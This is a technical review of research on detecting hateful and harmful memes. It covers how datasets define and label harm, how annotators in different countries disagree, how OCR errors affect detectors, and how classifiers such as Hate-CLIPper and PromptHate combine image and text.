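MAMI has the narrowest target. Its annotators marked whether a meme is misogynistic and, if so, whether it involves shaming, stereotypes, objectification or violence. A meme can have several of these types. *AMS_ADRN at SemEval-2022 Task 5* (2022), an entry to the competition that MAMI was released for, counts 5,000 misogynistic memes in the training set, of which 2,810 involve stereotypes and 953 violence. According to *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification* (2022), Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two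 raters, was 0.58 for the yes-or-no question but only 0.34 for the type. Scores on the yes-or-no question are therefore based on more reliable labels than scores on the type.

"Harmful" is much broader than "hateful". *GOAT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that draws on several of these datasets, defines harm as damage to individuals, organisations or society that goes beyond being offensive or hateful. A meme about a political party can be harmful in this sense without attacking anyone for a protected characteristic. Annotators of HarMeme and Harm-P originally chose between very harmful, partially harmful and harmless, but most later work merges the first two. A detector that flags only the worst memes will then score poorly, because the merged label also includes the partially harmful ones.

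The positive shares for Harm-P and MultiOFF use corrected class counts. Mei and colleagues list 91 offensive and 58 inoffensive memes in the MultiOFF test set, but their own results fit only if those two numbers are swapped. They report an accuracy of 63.1% and an F1 of 15.4 for GPT-4o on this set, and that accuracy means 55 errors on 149 memes. If 91 memes were offensive, a model with 55 errors would have caught at least 36 of them, so its F1 would be at least about 57. If 58 were offensive, a model that flagged seven memes, five of them correctly, would get exactly the reported accuracy and F1. The same check on Harm-P gives 173 harmful and 182 harmless test memes, again the reverse of their list.

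MultiOFF's test set is also too small to distinguish detectors with similar accuracy. It has 149 memes, so at 70% accuracy the margin of sampling error is about seven points either way, and a lead of two or three points is by itself weak evidence that one detector is better.

### The same memes under different definitions

Comparing datasets does not isolate the effect of the definition, because they contain different memes. Relabelling the same memes comes closer. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) pooled five public datasets and relabelled all 43,223 memes under a single definition of harm with five categories: discrimination, offensiveness, violence, vulgarity and antagonism. Antagonism, which has no counterpart in Facebook's definition of hate speech, covers hostile content meant to provoke social conflict or "destabilize public order". One of their examples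 is a meme that contrasts how the media treat Julian Assange and Mark Zuckerberg, without attacking either of them for a protected characteristic.

The relabelling changed 36% of the labels in the Hateful Memes dataset, 37% in HarMeme and 25% in MAMI. Gu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the difference in definitions. That is plausible, but their labelling method may also have contributed. GPT-4o wrote a first label and its reasoning for each meme, and two other models checked them. Experts then corrected 16% of the labels on which the models agreed, and labelled the memes from scratch where the models disagreed. An expert who starts from a model's argument may accept a doubtful label, so the difference in definitions alone may account for somewhat less than the 36% change in Hateful Memes.

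Herrmann and colleagues suspected that the single label "hateful" mixes up tone and content, so they re-annotated 2,030 memes with separate labels for incivility and intolerance. Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, segregation or stereotypes used to disqualify a group. Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled every meme, met to align their interpretations, and then revisited the memes on which the experts had disagreed. The majority decided the final label.

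| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Tone and content usually go together, but about a fifth of the memes are either intolerant in a civil tone (6%) or rude but tolerant (13%). A moderator who looks for rudeness would miss the first group and remove the second by mistake.

The original "hateful" label follows content, matching "intolerant" on 89% of the memes and "uncivil" on 80%. The two experts agreed about intolerance on 90% of the memes, so the old label is about as close to the new one as one expert is to another. Kappa for intolerance was 0.78 between the experts but about 0.4 between each expert and the non-expert. A platform that relies on briefly trained staff should expect agreement on its own labels to be closer to 0.4.

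The annotators found 63 politically intolerant memes, which deny the legitimacy of political opponents or call for their removal. The original label marks only 35% of these as hateful, compared with over 90% of the memes showing racism, religious intolerance or gender intolerance. Political memes make up only about a fifth of the mismatches between "hateful" and "intolerant", but the difference in definition explains those mismatches. Most of the others look like memes that annotators would disagree on under either definition.

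Other researchers have kept Facebook's limits on what counts as hateful. *AHA-Memes*, for example, makes the same exceptions for untargeted insults and attacks on terrorist groups. It labelled 5,000 Arabic memes for about $4,000. A platform whose rules differ from Facebook's could therefore label a few thousand of its own memes at modest cost, although checking them as thoroughly as the Hateful Memes dataset was checked would cost more.

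### The same memes in different countries

Annotators who share a definition can still disagree because of where they live. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) tested this in *Multi3Hate* with 300 memes built from 45 picture templates on an English-language meme site. They translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, had native speakers correct the translations, and produced each meme in all five languages. They recruited 445 people from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China and gave them all the United Nations definition of hate speech. At least five people from each country labelled every meme, and the majority decided that country's label.

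| Annotators from | Share they called hate speech | Agreement within the country (α) | GPT-4o's accuracy on their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 0.47 | 75.8% |
| Germany | 59% | 0.45 | 72.2% |
| Mexico | 55% | 0.39 | 69.2% |
| China | 63% | 0.43 | 68.7% |
| India | 60% | 0.40 | 63.1% |

The labels from all five countries matched on only 44% of the memes. Labels from any two countries matched on 74% on average, ranging from 67% for the United States and India to 78% for the United States and Germany. One meme has a caption about arriving in Cologne in time for New Year. Only the German annotators called it hate speech, presumably because they remembered the mass assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute over refugees.

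Culture does not account for most of the disagreement, though. Bui and colleagues also drew random groups of five annotations for each meme from all the countries combined, and two such groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average. Agreement between national groups was only five points lower, although the difference is larger than chance would explain. People within the same country also often disagreed, as the third column shows (α is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Agreement between the United States and India was 12 points lower than between the random groups. Seven people with ties to both countries explained the cases on which the two differed, and about 85% of their reasons concerned differences such as social norms, political history or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries.

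Agreement varied by topic, from 78% on religion to 61% on the LGBTQ+ memes, where the United States and China agreed on only 42%. The 42% figure comes from one topic with three picture templates, so probably from about 20 memes.

The last column of the table shows how well GPT-4o's answers matched each country's labels when it was given the English memes without examples. Across 50 combinations of model, language and input, the models matched the American labels best in 42. Bui and colleagues interpret this as a cultural bias toward the United States. The American annotators were also the most consistent, which may explain part of the pattern, since consistent labels are easier to match. But it cannot explain all of it, because the Indian labels were about as consistent as the Mexican ones, and GPT-4o matched the Indian labels much less well.

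The memes in this experiment were American or at least English in origin, but people elsewhere make their own. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared models on datasets in six languages and kept each dataset's own labels. The share of hateful memes ranged from 13% in the Arabic set to 58% in the German one, and the Spanish set has a separate label for inappropriate content, which covers another 21%. These shares reflect how researchers collected the memes and are a poor guide to how hateful each country's memes are. Designers can also choose the share, as in *FBHM* (2026), a test made by experts in which 67% of the memes are hateful.

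This makes scores in different languages hard to compare. With English instructions and no examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.76 on the Arabic memes and 0.61 on the Bengali ones, but the two sets also differ in definition, subject and the share of hateful memes. Wang and colleagues treat the German set as native but credit it to *Multi3Hate*, whose German memes are translations from English.

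Their translation experiment avoids most of these problems because it uses the same memes and labels throughout. It replaced each caption with a machine translation and left the picture alone, and every model did worse. In one Arabic meme, a partner complains during an argument with a phrase that literally means "you made me hate girls". Arabic speakers take it as comic exaggeration, roughly "you've put me off dating", but a model given the English version classified it as hate against women. Native speakers had rated the Arabic-to-English translations 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so even a translation that people consider good can change a model's classification. Some of the drop in performance may have occurred because the original words were still printed on the picture, so a model that could read them received two different versions of the text.

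## Getting the words out of the image

A detector that uses OCR to read a meme's text passes any misread words to its classifier. Kiela and colleagues supply exact captions with the Hateful Memes dataset, so OCR errors don't affect the scores of models that use those captions.

### From pixels to a line of text

Facebook built an OCR system called Rosetta for its own platforms. According to Facebook's *Rosetta* (2018), a post on the company's engineering blog, the system extracted text from more than a billion images and video frames a day, and other programs used that text to find posts that broke the rules on hate speech. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes how the system worked.

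First, a neural network finds the text. Rosetta shrinks the image until its longer side is 800 pixels, and an object detector then draws a box around each word. Shrinking saves computing time but makes small letters harder to detect. In a screenshot 2,000 pixels tall, letters 20 pixels high end up 8 pixels high. Training on a public collection of photographs with shop signs and similar text did not prepare the detector well for captions laid over pictures, so the team printed random words on about 400,000 public photos, trained the detector on those, and then fine-tuned it on real images that people had annotated. The final detector was 57% better than one trained on the artificial images alone.

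A second network recognises the characters. It reads each box from left to right and, at each position, gives the most likely character or a blank. The program then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G" becomes "LEARNING". The blanks preserve double letters. "S-M-E-L-L" becomes "SMELL", but if the network leaves out the last blank, "S-M-E-LL" becomes "SMEL". A badly drawn box also causes errors, although in about 37% of cases where detection went wrong, the recogniser still read the word with only one wrong character.

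The boxes then have to go into reading order. A simple program sorts lines from top to bottom and words from left to right, which works for captions above and below a picture but fails on side-by-side panels. Suppose the left panel has "before coffee" over "go away" and the right one has "after coffee" over "good morning". Sorting by line gives "before coffee after coffee go away good morning", which has the right words but loses the joke. Arabic runs from right to left. Facebook had the recogniser treat Arabic words as if they ran from left to right and reversed the characters afterwards, which let a single model handle both kinds of script.

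The last step is cleaning the text. Hegde, Coelho and Shetty, in *HASOC-Meme*, describe a typical routine for memes in Indian languages. They converted different encodings of the same Bengali character into one, removed special characters and repeated punctuation, put everything into lower case and deleted extra spaces. They kept "!" and "?" because these carry sentiment. Some researchers also discard words that the OCR software was unsure about. This removes junk, but it can also remove a word essential to the meme's meaning, because OCR software is more likely to give low confidence scores to words in odd positions or over busy backgrounds.

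### Character and word error rates

To measure OCR errors, a researcher types out the correct text and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn the OCR output into it. This count is the Levenshtein distance. Dividing it by the length of the correct text gives the character error rate (CER):

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of characters the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it missed, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words. Both can exceed 100%, for example when the software adds a long website name from the corner of a meme with a two-word caption.

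The skunk caption, "love the way you smell today", has 28 characters with spaces and six words. Suppose the software reads one letter wrong:

| OCR output | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| love the way you smell todav | 1/28 = 3.6% | 1/6 = 17% |
| love the way you small today | 1/28 = 3.6% | 1/6 = 17% |

The two mistakes have the same error rate but very different effects. A text encoder splits the caption into words or parts of words and looks up a vector for each. Misreading "today" as "todav" leaves an odd fragment at the end of a sentence whose meaning is still clear. Misreading "smell" as "small" produces a valid word with a different vector and removes the only word that connected the sentence to a skunk. A classifier that had learned to link smells with skunks can no longer make that link, although the OCR software got 27 of 28 characters right.

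Error rates can also make a mistake look worse than it is. If the software reads every word correctly but puts "you smell today" before "love the way", the word error rate is 100%, though a person would still understand the sentence. A low average error rate on a set of memes is therefore a reason to trust the OCR software, but measuring how much the remaining errors hurt the classifier requires testing it on the extracted text.

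### Memes from Pinterest

In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested models trained on the Hateful Memes dataset, giving them either the supplied text or text that Tesseract, a free OCR program, had extracted from the same memes. They also collected 2,840 memes with no supplied text from the image-sharing site Pinterest and tested the models on a sample of those.

About 15% of the Pinterest memes were only text, and 7% were screenshots, such as pictures of a chat. The Facebook memes all had white letters with a black edge, while many Pinterest memes had their text on a plain background outside the picture. OCR software works better if a filter first turns the image black and white in a way that makes the letters stand out, and the best filter depends on the lettering. Kirk and colleagues scored the output from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched a typed transcript,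 regardless of order. With a filter tuned for Pinterest memes, EasyOCR, another free program, scored 0.67 on those memes but 0.32 on Facebook memes.

The table gives F1 scores for the detectors. The late-fusion, Concat BERT and MMBT-Grid models are the 2020 baselines that combine image and text. Image-Grid and the CLIP classifier receive no separate text, so their first two figures are the same.

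| Model | Facebook memes, supplied text | Facebook memes, OCR text | Pinterest memes, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text BERT | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Late Fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Image-Grid | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP image encoder, linear classifier | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The first two columns give the clearest evidence on the effect of OCR, because only the text differs between them. The text-only model lost almost nine points, and the models that combine image and text lost three to seven. Late fusion lost the least, probably because half of its score comes from an image network that OCR errors cannot affect.

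The Pinterest column is harder to interpret because the pictures, subjects and labels all change along with the text. Kirk and colleagues labelled these memes by the search words used to find them, such as "sexist" or "wholesome". When they checked 100 by hand, 10 of the 50 "hateful" ones were harmless and 3 of the 50 "harmless" ones were hateful. They write that all three combined models did worse on Pinterest memes than on Facebook memes with OCR text, but their figures show MMBT-Grid doing slightly better on the Pinterest memes.

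All of these F1 scores are low. If they are for the hateful class, as the paper's wording suggests, a program that flags every meme would score 0.54 on samples that are 37% hateful, and only the CLIP classifier in the table beats that. The other models evidently flagged too few hateful memes at their fixed threshold. Some of the loss from OCR may therefore come from scores that slipped below the threshold, and a platform could partly recover it by lowering the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have shown whether the models also got worse at ranking hateful memes above harmless ones.

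Kirk and colleagues conclude that scores on the Hateful Memes dataset overestimate real-world performance. This seems right for detectors that depend on a text encoder, though the size of the gap will differ with newer OCR software. Their most useful result for someone building a detector is that CLIP's image encoder, which can read some text by itself, did as well on Pinterest memes as on the ones it was trained on (last row of the table).

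### Languages other than English

OCR software needs examples of each script, and many languages have few. *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context* describes the shortage of Southeast Asian language data as a main obstacle to moderating memes in the region.

In 2024 the national programme AI Singapore ran the Online Safety Prize Challenge, a competition to build detectors that could handle memes in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The system that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *OSPC* came first on the public leaderboard. It used a fast multilingual OCR program, PP-OCR, and accepted the result if the confidence was above 0.9. Lower confidence usually meant that the text was in Tamil or hard to read, so the system tried a second OCR model, TrOCR. The team trained TrOCR on about 52,000 pictures made by image generators, on which they printed text in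 the four languages in random places, fonts, sizes and colours.

Qwen, the language model that judged the memes, was weak in Tamil, so the system first translated Tamil text into English, which the team acknowledges can lose nuance. Qwen then received the text and an automatic description of the picture, and the probability it gave to answering "Yes" was the score. The system reached an AUROC of 77.5, compared with 57.0 for the better of two older models the team lists. The paper does not break the result down by component or language, so it is unclear how much the careful OCR contributed.

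HASOC-meme 2025, a competition on memes in Bengali, Hindi, Gujarati and Bodo, did the OCR for its entrants. In *Overview of the HASOC Track at FIRE 2025*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues say they collected real memes from social media and search engines and removed those whose resolution was too low to read the text. In *A Multi-Modal Ensemble Approach for Hate Speech and Offensive Content Detection*, Bohra and Sharma report that entrants received OCR text for both the training and test memes, and describe it as noisy and often a mixture of languages.

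Entrants had to judge each meme's sentiment, sarcasm, vulgarity and abuse. The final score is the average macro-F1 over the four tasks, so it is not a score for hate detection. The table shows the best result in each language. It also shows an experiment from *A Transformer-based approach to Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, in which Prakash, Kedia and colleagues trained a model on the OCR text alone and then added image features from CLIP.

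| Language | Training + test memes | OCR text only | OCR text and image | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 2,693 + 1,821 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.628 |
| Gujarati | 889 + 604 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.675 |
| Hindi | 1,141 + 769 | 0.57 | about the same | 0.657 |
| Bodo | 378 + 254 | 0.55 | worse | 0.631 |

Prakash and colleagues think the Bengali pictures carried much of the meaning and the Bodo pictures little. The Bengali gain is large enough to take seriously. The Bodo result probably reflects their model more than the memes, because the winning Bodo entry, by Hegde and colleagues, used the images. With only 378 training memes, a model can easily learn accidental patterns from picture features.

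Entrants had only the OCR text and no typed transcript, so these results cannot show how many points they lost to misread words. Removing unreadable memes also made the task easier than it would be on a platform, where some memes are blurred and repeatedly copied.

### Three ways to give a model the words

The simplest arrangement, used in most of the systems above, passes the output of a separate OCR program to a text encoder or a language model. Each part takes little compute and is easy to replace, and a moderator can read the transcript to check what text the detector received. However, every mistake carries forward to the next step. If a language model also gets the picture only as a written description, it is limited by the quality of that description. Cao and colleagues found that some of their automatic descriptions were too simple or failed to recognise historical figures.

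A large VLM can instead read the words directly from the image, which preserves their position on the picture, but small lettering is again a problem. *FBHM*, the 2026 test set made by experts, estimates the computing required for a model that receives each meme at 336 × 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide. At that size, a letter 20 pixels high on a meme 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 7 pixels, half the height of one square. Newer models often accept larger images, which helps.

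A detector can also give the VLM both the image and a transcript. The transcript adds few tokens: in the same setting, the image takes up 576 and a short caption perhaps a dozen. The model can in principle use the image to correct an error in the transcript, but it may also rely on the incorrect text.

*Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with and without the meme's text. It tested five open models, without fine-tuning, on samples from the Hateful Memes dataset, MAMI, HarMeme and Harm-P. Some prompts also included the dataset's definition of hateful, misogynistic or harmful. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four datasets, for prompts that asked only for a label.

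| Model | Definition in prompt | Image only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS 9B | no | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | no | 35.3 | 41.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | yes | 45.8 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | no | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | yes | 57.9 | 62.0 |

Rizwan and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for an explanation, and they left out combinations in which a model too often failed to give a usable answer. That leaves 13 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the meme's text. Including the text helped in nine pairs, by up to 12 points, and hurt in four, by up to 5. The weaker models gained the most. Even the best combination reached only 62. Since the models did poorly even when given the text, their main difficulty was probably judging the memes.

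Rizwan and colleagues examined 799 memes that LLaVA-1.5 13B got wrong and found that many of the hateful ones it missed in the Hateful Memes sample had very small lettering. Small lettering cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompt in this test included the memes' text. These memes also tended to contain many objects or colours, and the model sometimes answered correctly when the researchers covered part of the image with a white patch.

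All five models date from 2023. Newer models read printed text much better, so they probably gain less from a transcript of an ordinary caption. CLIP's results give some support for this, since it scored only slightly higher with the supplied text than with its image encoder alone.

A transcript can also help check a model's explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs to label 500 memes from the Hateful Memes development set and explain each label. In one case, LLaVA correctly called a misogynistic meme hateful, but its explanation quoted a phrase that did not appear in the meme. In another, GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme, but its explanation cited the harmless stock phrase at the start and ignored the words that made the meme racist. These examples do not show how often such errors happen. Both answers count as correct when measuring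 accuracy, but the explanations would mislead a moderator who relied on them. With a transcript, a program can at least check whether a quoted phrase appears in the meme.

Someone choosing between these arrangements can test them with little effort on a few hundred memes from their platform. They type out the words by hand, then run the detector with the typed text, with the OCR text and with no text. The drop in performance from typed to OCR text is due to OCR errors. If the detector is a VLM, the drop from typed text to no text is how much it loses by reading the words from the image itself.

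### Unusual lettering and false alarms

Models that handle ordinary captions well can still fail on unusual lettering. *FBHM* found that unusual lettering was the largest source of false alarms, in which a harmless meme is labelled hateful, in every model whose errors it analysed, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

According to the researchers, the models lose the friendly part of the message but still recognise the name of, say, a religious group amid the garbled text, and they have learned to associate such names with hate. This would mean that the errors fall mostly on people who mention a group kindly, including its own members. Adjusting one of the open models with 500 examples from the benchmark reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them.

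The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers sorted the wrong answers into clusters of similar memes and looked for what the memes in each cluster had in common. Testing the same memes with ordinary lettering, or with the correct text supplied in the prompt, would show whether the lettering caused the errors. The size of the clusters also depends on the benchmark's design. It contains ten versions of every basic meme, one for each target group, so a single difficult design can produce up to ten false alarms. The finding is therefore a poor guide to how common this mistake is on a platform, where most memes use ordinary type. It does show that even fairly recent models still have trouble reading the words.

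### Removing the words from the picture

Some systems use OCR to remove the text from the image. A program uses the boxes OCR draws around the words to find which pixels to erase, then fills the gaps to match the surrounding picture. According to *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022), the winner of the 2020 competition did this to give the image part of its system a clean picture.

The main reason to erase a meme's text from the image is that many image models were trained on ordinary photographs. Large white letters across a face or an animal hide part of it and add shapes that are rare in those photos, so erasing them makes the picture more like the training data. It also keeps the image and text inputs separate, as tests such as EMAP require.

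Removing the text from the image may hurt detection when the image encoder can read, as CLIP's can, because it discards information. Poor inpainting can also damage the picture. Removal therefore suits detectors that combine a separate text encoder with an image network that cannot read, and makes less sense for a large vision-language model.

### Position, speaker and tone

Even a perfect transcript omits where the words appeared in the image. For example, a photo might show a skunk on the left and a bunch of roses on the right, with the single word "you" printed on it. The meme is an insult if the word is on the skunk and a compliment if it is on the roses. The transcript is "you" in both cases, and once a program has erased the word, the pictures are identical too. A detector that receives only the transcript and the cleaned picture must give both memes the same score, so it gets one of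 them wrong however good its OCR and encoders are.

Many memes put labels on the people or objects in a picture, and a label that names a group can be harmless on one object and dehumanising on another. OCR software locates each word by drawing a box around it, and Rosetta stored these positions with the text. The information is lost only when the next program receives the words as a plain string, so a detector can keep it by passing on the positions or the original image.

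Identifying the speaker is harder. In a screenshot of a chat, the side of the screen or the colour of a bubble shows who wrote which message, but the transcript runs the messages together, so an insult and the reply that condemns it look like one statement. Among the harmful memes that LLaVA-1.5 13B missed in HarMeme and Harm-P, Rizwan and colleagues found many invented conversations between politicians. The model had the text of these memes, but to understand them it also had to work out which politician was supposed to have said what.

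Tone is lost mostly when the text is cleaned. Capital letters can mean shouting, but converting the text to lower case removes them. Plain transcripts also leave out changes in size or typeface, which can mark a word as sarcastic. Prakash and colleagues suggest replacing plain OCR text with models such as LayoutLM, which use the arrangement of words on the page as well as the words themselves, but they did not test this on memes. Such models would recover the position of a label more easily than a sarcastic tone, which often depends on knowing how people normally use a phrase.

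## Training a classifier on image and text features

Many detectors output a score and no words. After the fusion step, a small final layer converts the combined image and text vectors into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the program compares this number, $\hat y$, with the label $y$ (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless) using a loss called cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -y\log\hat y-(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$$

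A hateful meme scored 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one scored 0.4 has a loss of 0.92. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and goes through the whole training set this way, often 20 or 30 times.

Researchers tested these classifiers on different parts of the Hateful Memes dataset, so their overall scores are hard to compare. Comparing each system's scores with and without a given component is more useful.

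### The transformers of 2020

Most leading entrants in the 2020 competition fine-tuned transformers that other researchers had pretrained on captioned photographs. Velioglu and Rose, who came third, used VisualBERT, one of the early-fusion baselines. This model puts vectors for the text's tokens (words or parts of words) and for regions of the picture into one sequence.

In every layer of the transformer, attention updates each element's vector with a weighted average of all the elements' vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. If the region with the skunk has a weight of 0.6 in the average for the token "smell", most of the average comes from that region. After the last layer, a small classifier turns a summary vector into the score.

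These models were trained on photographs with captions that describe them, but a meme's text rarely describes its picture. Zhu (2020), in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain*, reports an AUROC of only 0.71 for leading models of this type when used unchanged. Zhu's system won the competition with 0.845.

### What the winning entry added

Zhu combined four transformers: VL-BERT, UNITER, VILLA and ERNIE-Vil. Different models make different mistakes, so combining their scores tends to cancel out some of the errors. Zhu also gave some of the models information they could hardly have learned from 8,500 memes.

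Zhu's program added labels from two sources to the text as extra tokens, each tied to part of the picture. The token "bowler hat", for example, would carry the image features of the region with the hat. One source was Google's Web Entity Detection, a paid service that suggests names and phrases connected with an image. It can identify a celebrity or a historical event where an ordinary object detector would output only "person". The other was FairFace, a classifier that predicts race and gender from a face. The program matched each face to the box around that person before adding the labels.

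The labels clearly helped VL-BERT and ERNIE-Vil on the development set, but UNITER and another model, Oscar, did no better or did worse with entity labels. Zhu suggests that VL-BERT and ERNIE-Vil are better at linking words to image regions or at representing text. Extra information may therefore not help a model that has few examples to learn from.

The competition's organisers wrote in their report that race and gender labels of this kind raise ethical dilemmas. A detector that enforces rules about protected groups needs some information about whom a meme targets. But a face is poor evidence of a person's race or gender, and a platform using this method would be running a race classifier on its users' photographs.

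Zhu's other addition needed no outside labels. UNITER had been pretrained partly to predict whether a sentence matches a picture. Developers usually replace the layer that makes this prediction with one that has random weights. Zhu kept the original layer and swapped its two outputs, so that "match" became "benign" and "no match" became "hateful". AUROC on the development set rose from 0.765 to 0.778.

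Checking whether the text matches the picture suits text confounders, since "skunks have a very particular smell" describes a skunk and "love the way you smell today" does not. It should help less with image confounders, because "love the way you smell today" doesn't describe roses either. Zhu points out that many harmless jokes also have text that doesn't match the picture.

Zhu did not report how much the ensemble contributed, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gain over unmodified models came from each change. The system also took a lot of computing to run, with four transformers, an object detector, a face classifier and an outside service.

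### Multiplying CLIP's vectors

CLIP made much simpler systems possible. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) froze both of CLIP's encoders, so training did not change their weights. It added a small trainable projection layer after each encoder to turn the encoder's output into a 1,024-element vector suited to memes.

The next step multiplies every element of the image vector $p$ by every element of the text vector $q$. The result is an outer product, which Kumar and Nandakumar call the feature interaction matrix:

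$$R = p \otimes q, \qquad R_{jk} = p_j\,q_k$$

Two-element vectors are enough to show why this helps. Suppose the first element represents smell and the second represents company. The skunk is then $(1,0)$ and the tumbleweed $(0,1)$, while "love the way you smell today" is $(1,0)$ and "look how many people love you" is $(0,1)$. The four combinations give:

| Image and text | Matrix $R$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
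| skunk, smell sentence | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | mean |
| tumbleweed, love sentence | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | mean |
| skunk, love sentence | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | harmless |
| tumbleweed, smell sentence | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | harmless |

A classifier that adds the two diagonal entries and ignores the rest gives both mean memes a score of 1 and both harmless ones a score of 0. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then classifies all four correctly, which no model that adds an image score to a text score can do.

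The full matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about a million, and connecting them to a layer of 1,024 units takes more than a billion weights. Kumar and Nandakumar therefore also tried keeping only the diagonal, which contains the product of each element of the image vector and the element in the same position in the text vector. This works only if related features are in the same positions in both vectors. CLIP's training encourages that by giving matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and the projection layers can improve the alignment.

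They compared both versions with a baseline that concatenates the two vectors. The scores are AUROC, and "layers" is the number of layers between the fusion step and the output.

| Fusion | Layers | Trainable weights | Development set | Seen test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end to end | 1 | 3.9 million | 76.7 | 79.9 |
| end to end | 3 | 6 million | 79.0 | 83.7 |
| full matrix | 1 | 1.1 billion | 82.6 | 85.1 |
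| full matrix | 3 | 1.1 billion | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| diagonal only | 1 | 2.9 million | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| diagonal only | 3 | 5 million | 81.6 | 85.8 |

The diagonal adds 5.6 points over the baseline with one layer but only 2.1 with three. A deeper network can learn interactions from vectors placed end to end, so supplying the products directly helps less. The full matrix did best on the development set but not on the test set, where its score fell by 2.4 points with two more layers. That instability is unsurprising with a billion weights and 8,500 training memes.

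The choice of encoder affected performance far more than the choice of fusion method did. AUROC fell below 59 with image and text encoders that, unlike CLIP's, had not been trained together, and below 63 when CLIP's weights were fine-tuned.

Multiplication also helped less on other data. On a set of memes labelled for propaganda techniques, the diagonal did no better than the baseline, though the full matrix gained about 1.5 points. On Tamil memes all three did equally well. Burbi and colleagues found that Hate-CLIPper beat a simple sum of CLIP's two vectors by 1.4 points of AUROC on the unseen test set of Hateful Memes, but by only 0.3 on HarMeme. The products seem to help most on Hateful Memes, which its makers filled with confounders. The gain is modest even on that dataset, perhaps because CLIP's image encoder can read the overlaid text and so already combines some of the information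 from image and text.

Other designs also leave CLIP frozen and change the small trained parts around it. To limit overfitting on small meme datasets, *MemeCLIP* (2024) uses adapters, small layers whose output is added to the original vector. Mei and colleagues list accuracies on PrideMM of 76.1% for MemeCLIP and 75.5% for Hate-CLIPper, a difference of about three memes in a test set of 507.

### Turning the image into words

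A language model trained on a large amount of text may have learned that people associate skunks with bad smells. A detector can use this association by describing the picture in words and classifying the description together with the meme's text. Some 2020 entrants already used captions as an extra input. Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Multimodal Learning for Hateful Memes Detection*, added an image captioner to their detector, and *Detecting Hateful Memes Using a Multimodal Deep Ensemble* (2020) used attention to link captions with the meme's text.

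PromptHate classifies memes using only text as input. In *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023) first remove the overlaid text from the image and use a captioning model, ClipCap, to describe the remaining picture. They then write out the meme's text and the caption, followed by "It was" and a blank. For the skunk meme, the input might be "love the way you smell today. a skunk standing on grass. It was ___." After this they add two labelled memes as examples, a harmless one completed with "good" and a hateful one completed with "bad". The language model RoBERTa computes the probability of each of these two words filling the blank, and the probabilities are used as the scores.

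RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks, so PromptHate's fill-in-the-blank format uses an ability the model already has. Fine-tuning on the labelled memes still changes its weights. On the 500 development memes, PromptHate had an average AUROC of 81.5 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The same model and inputs with an ordinary classification layer averaged 76.3, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Some of the ordinary runs were probably about as good as PromptHate and others failed badly, so part of the gain is more consistent results.

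Removing the two example memes lowered the score by only 1.1 points. The choice of words for the blank mattered mainly when there were few labeled memes, evidently because the model then depends on what the words already mean. Using "hate" for harmless memes and "normal" for hateful ones lowered AUROC by 0.7 points with the full training set, but by 7 points with a tenth of it.

PromptHate also used web entities and FairFace labels, and without them its AUROC fell to 76.8. The cause was often a caption such as "A woman on a sofa", which is accurate but omits details that would identify the target of an attack. In *Pro-Cap*, Cao, Hee and colleagues (2023) therefore asked BLIP-2, a frozen VLM, what the image shows, then about the person's race, gender, religion, nationality and any disability, and about animals. They also asked whether the image contained a person and whether it contained an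 animal, and discarded the related answers if it did not. The remaining answers replaced PromptHate's caption.

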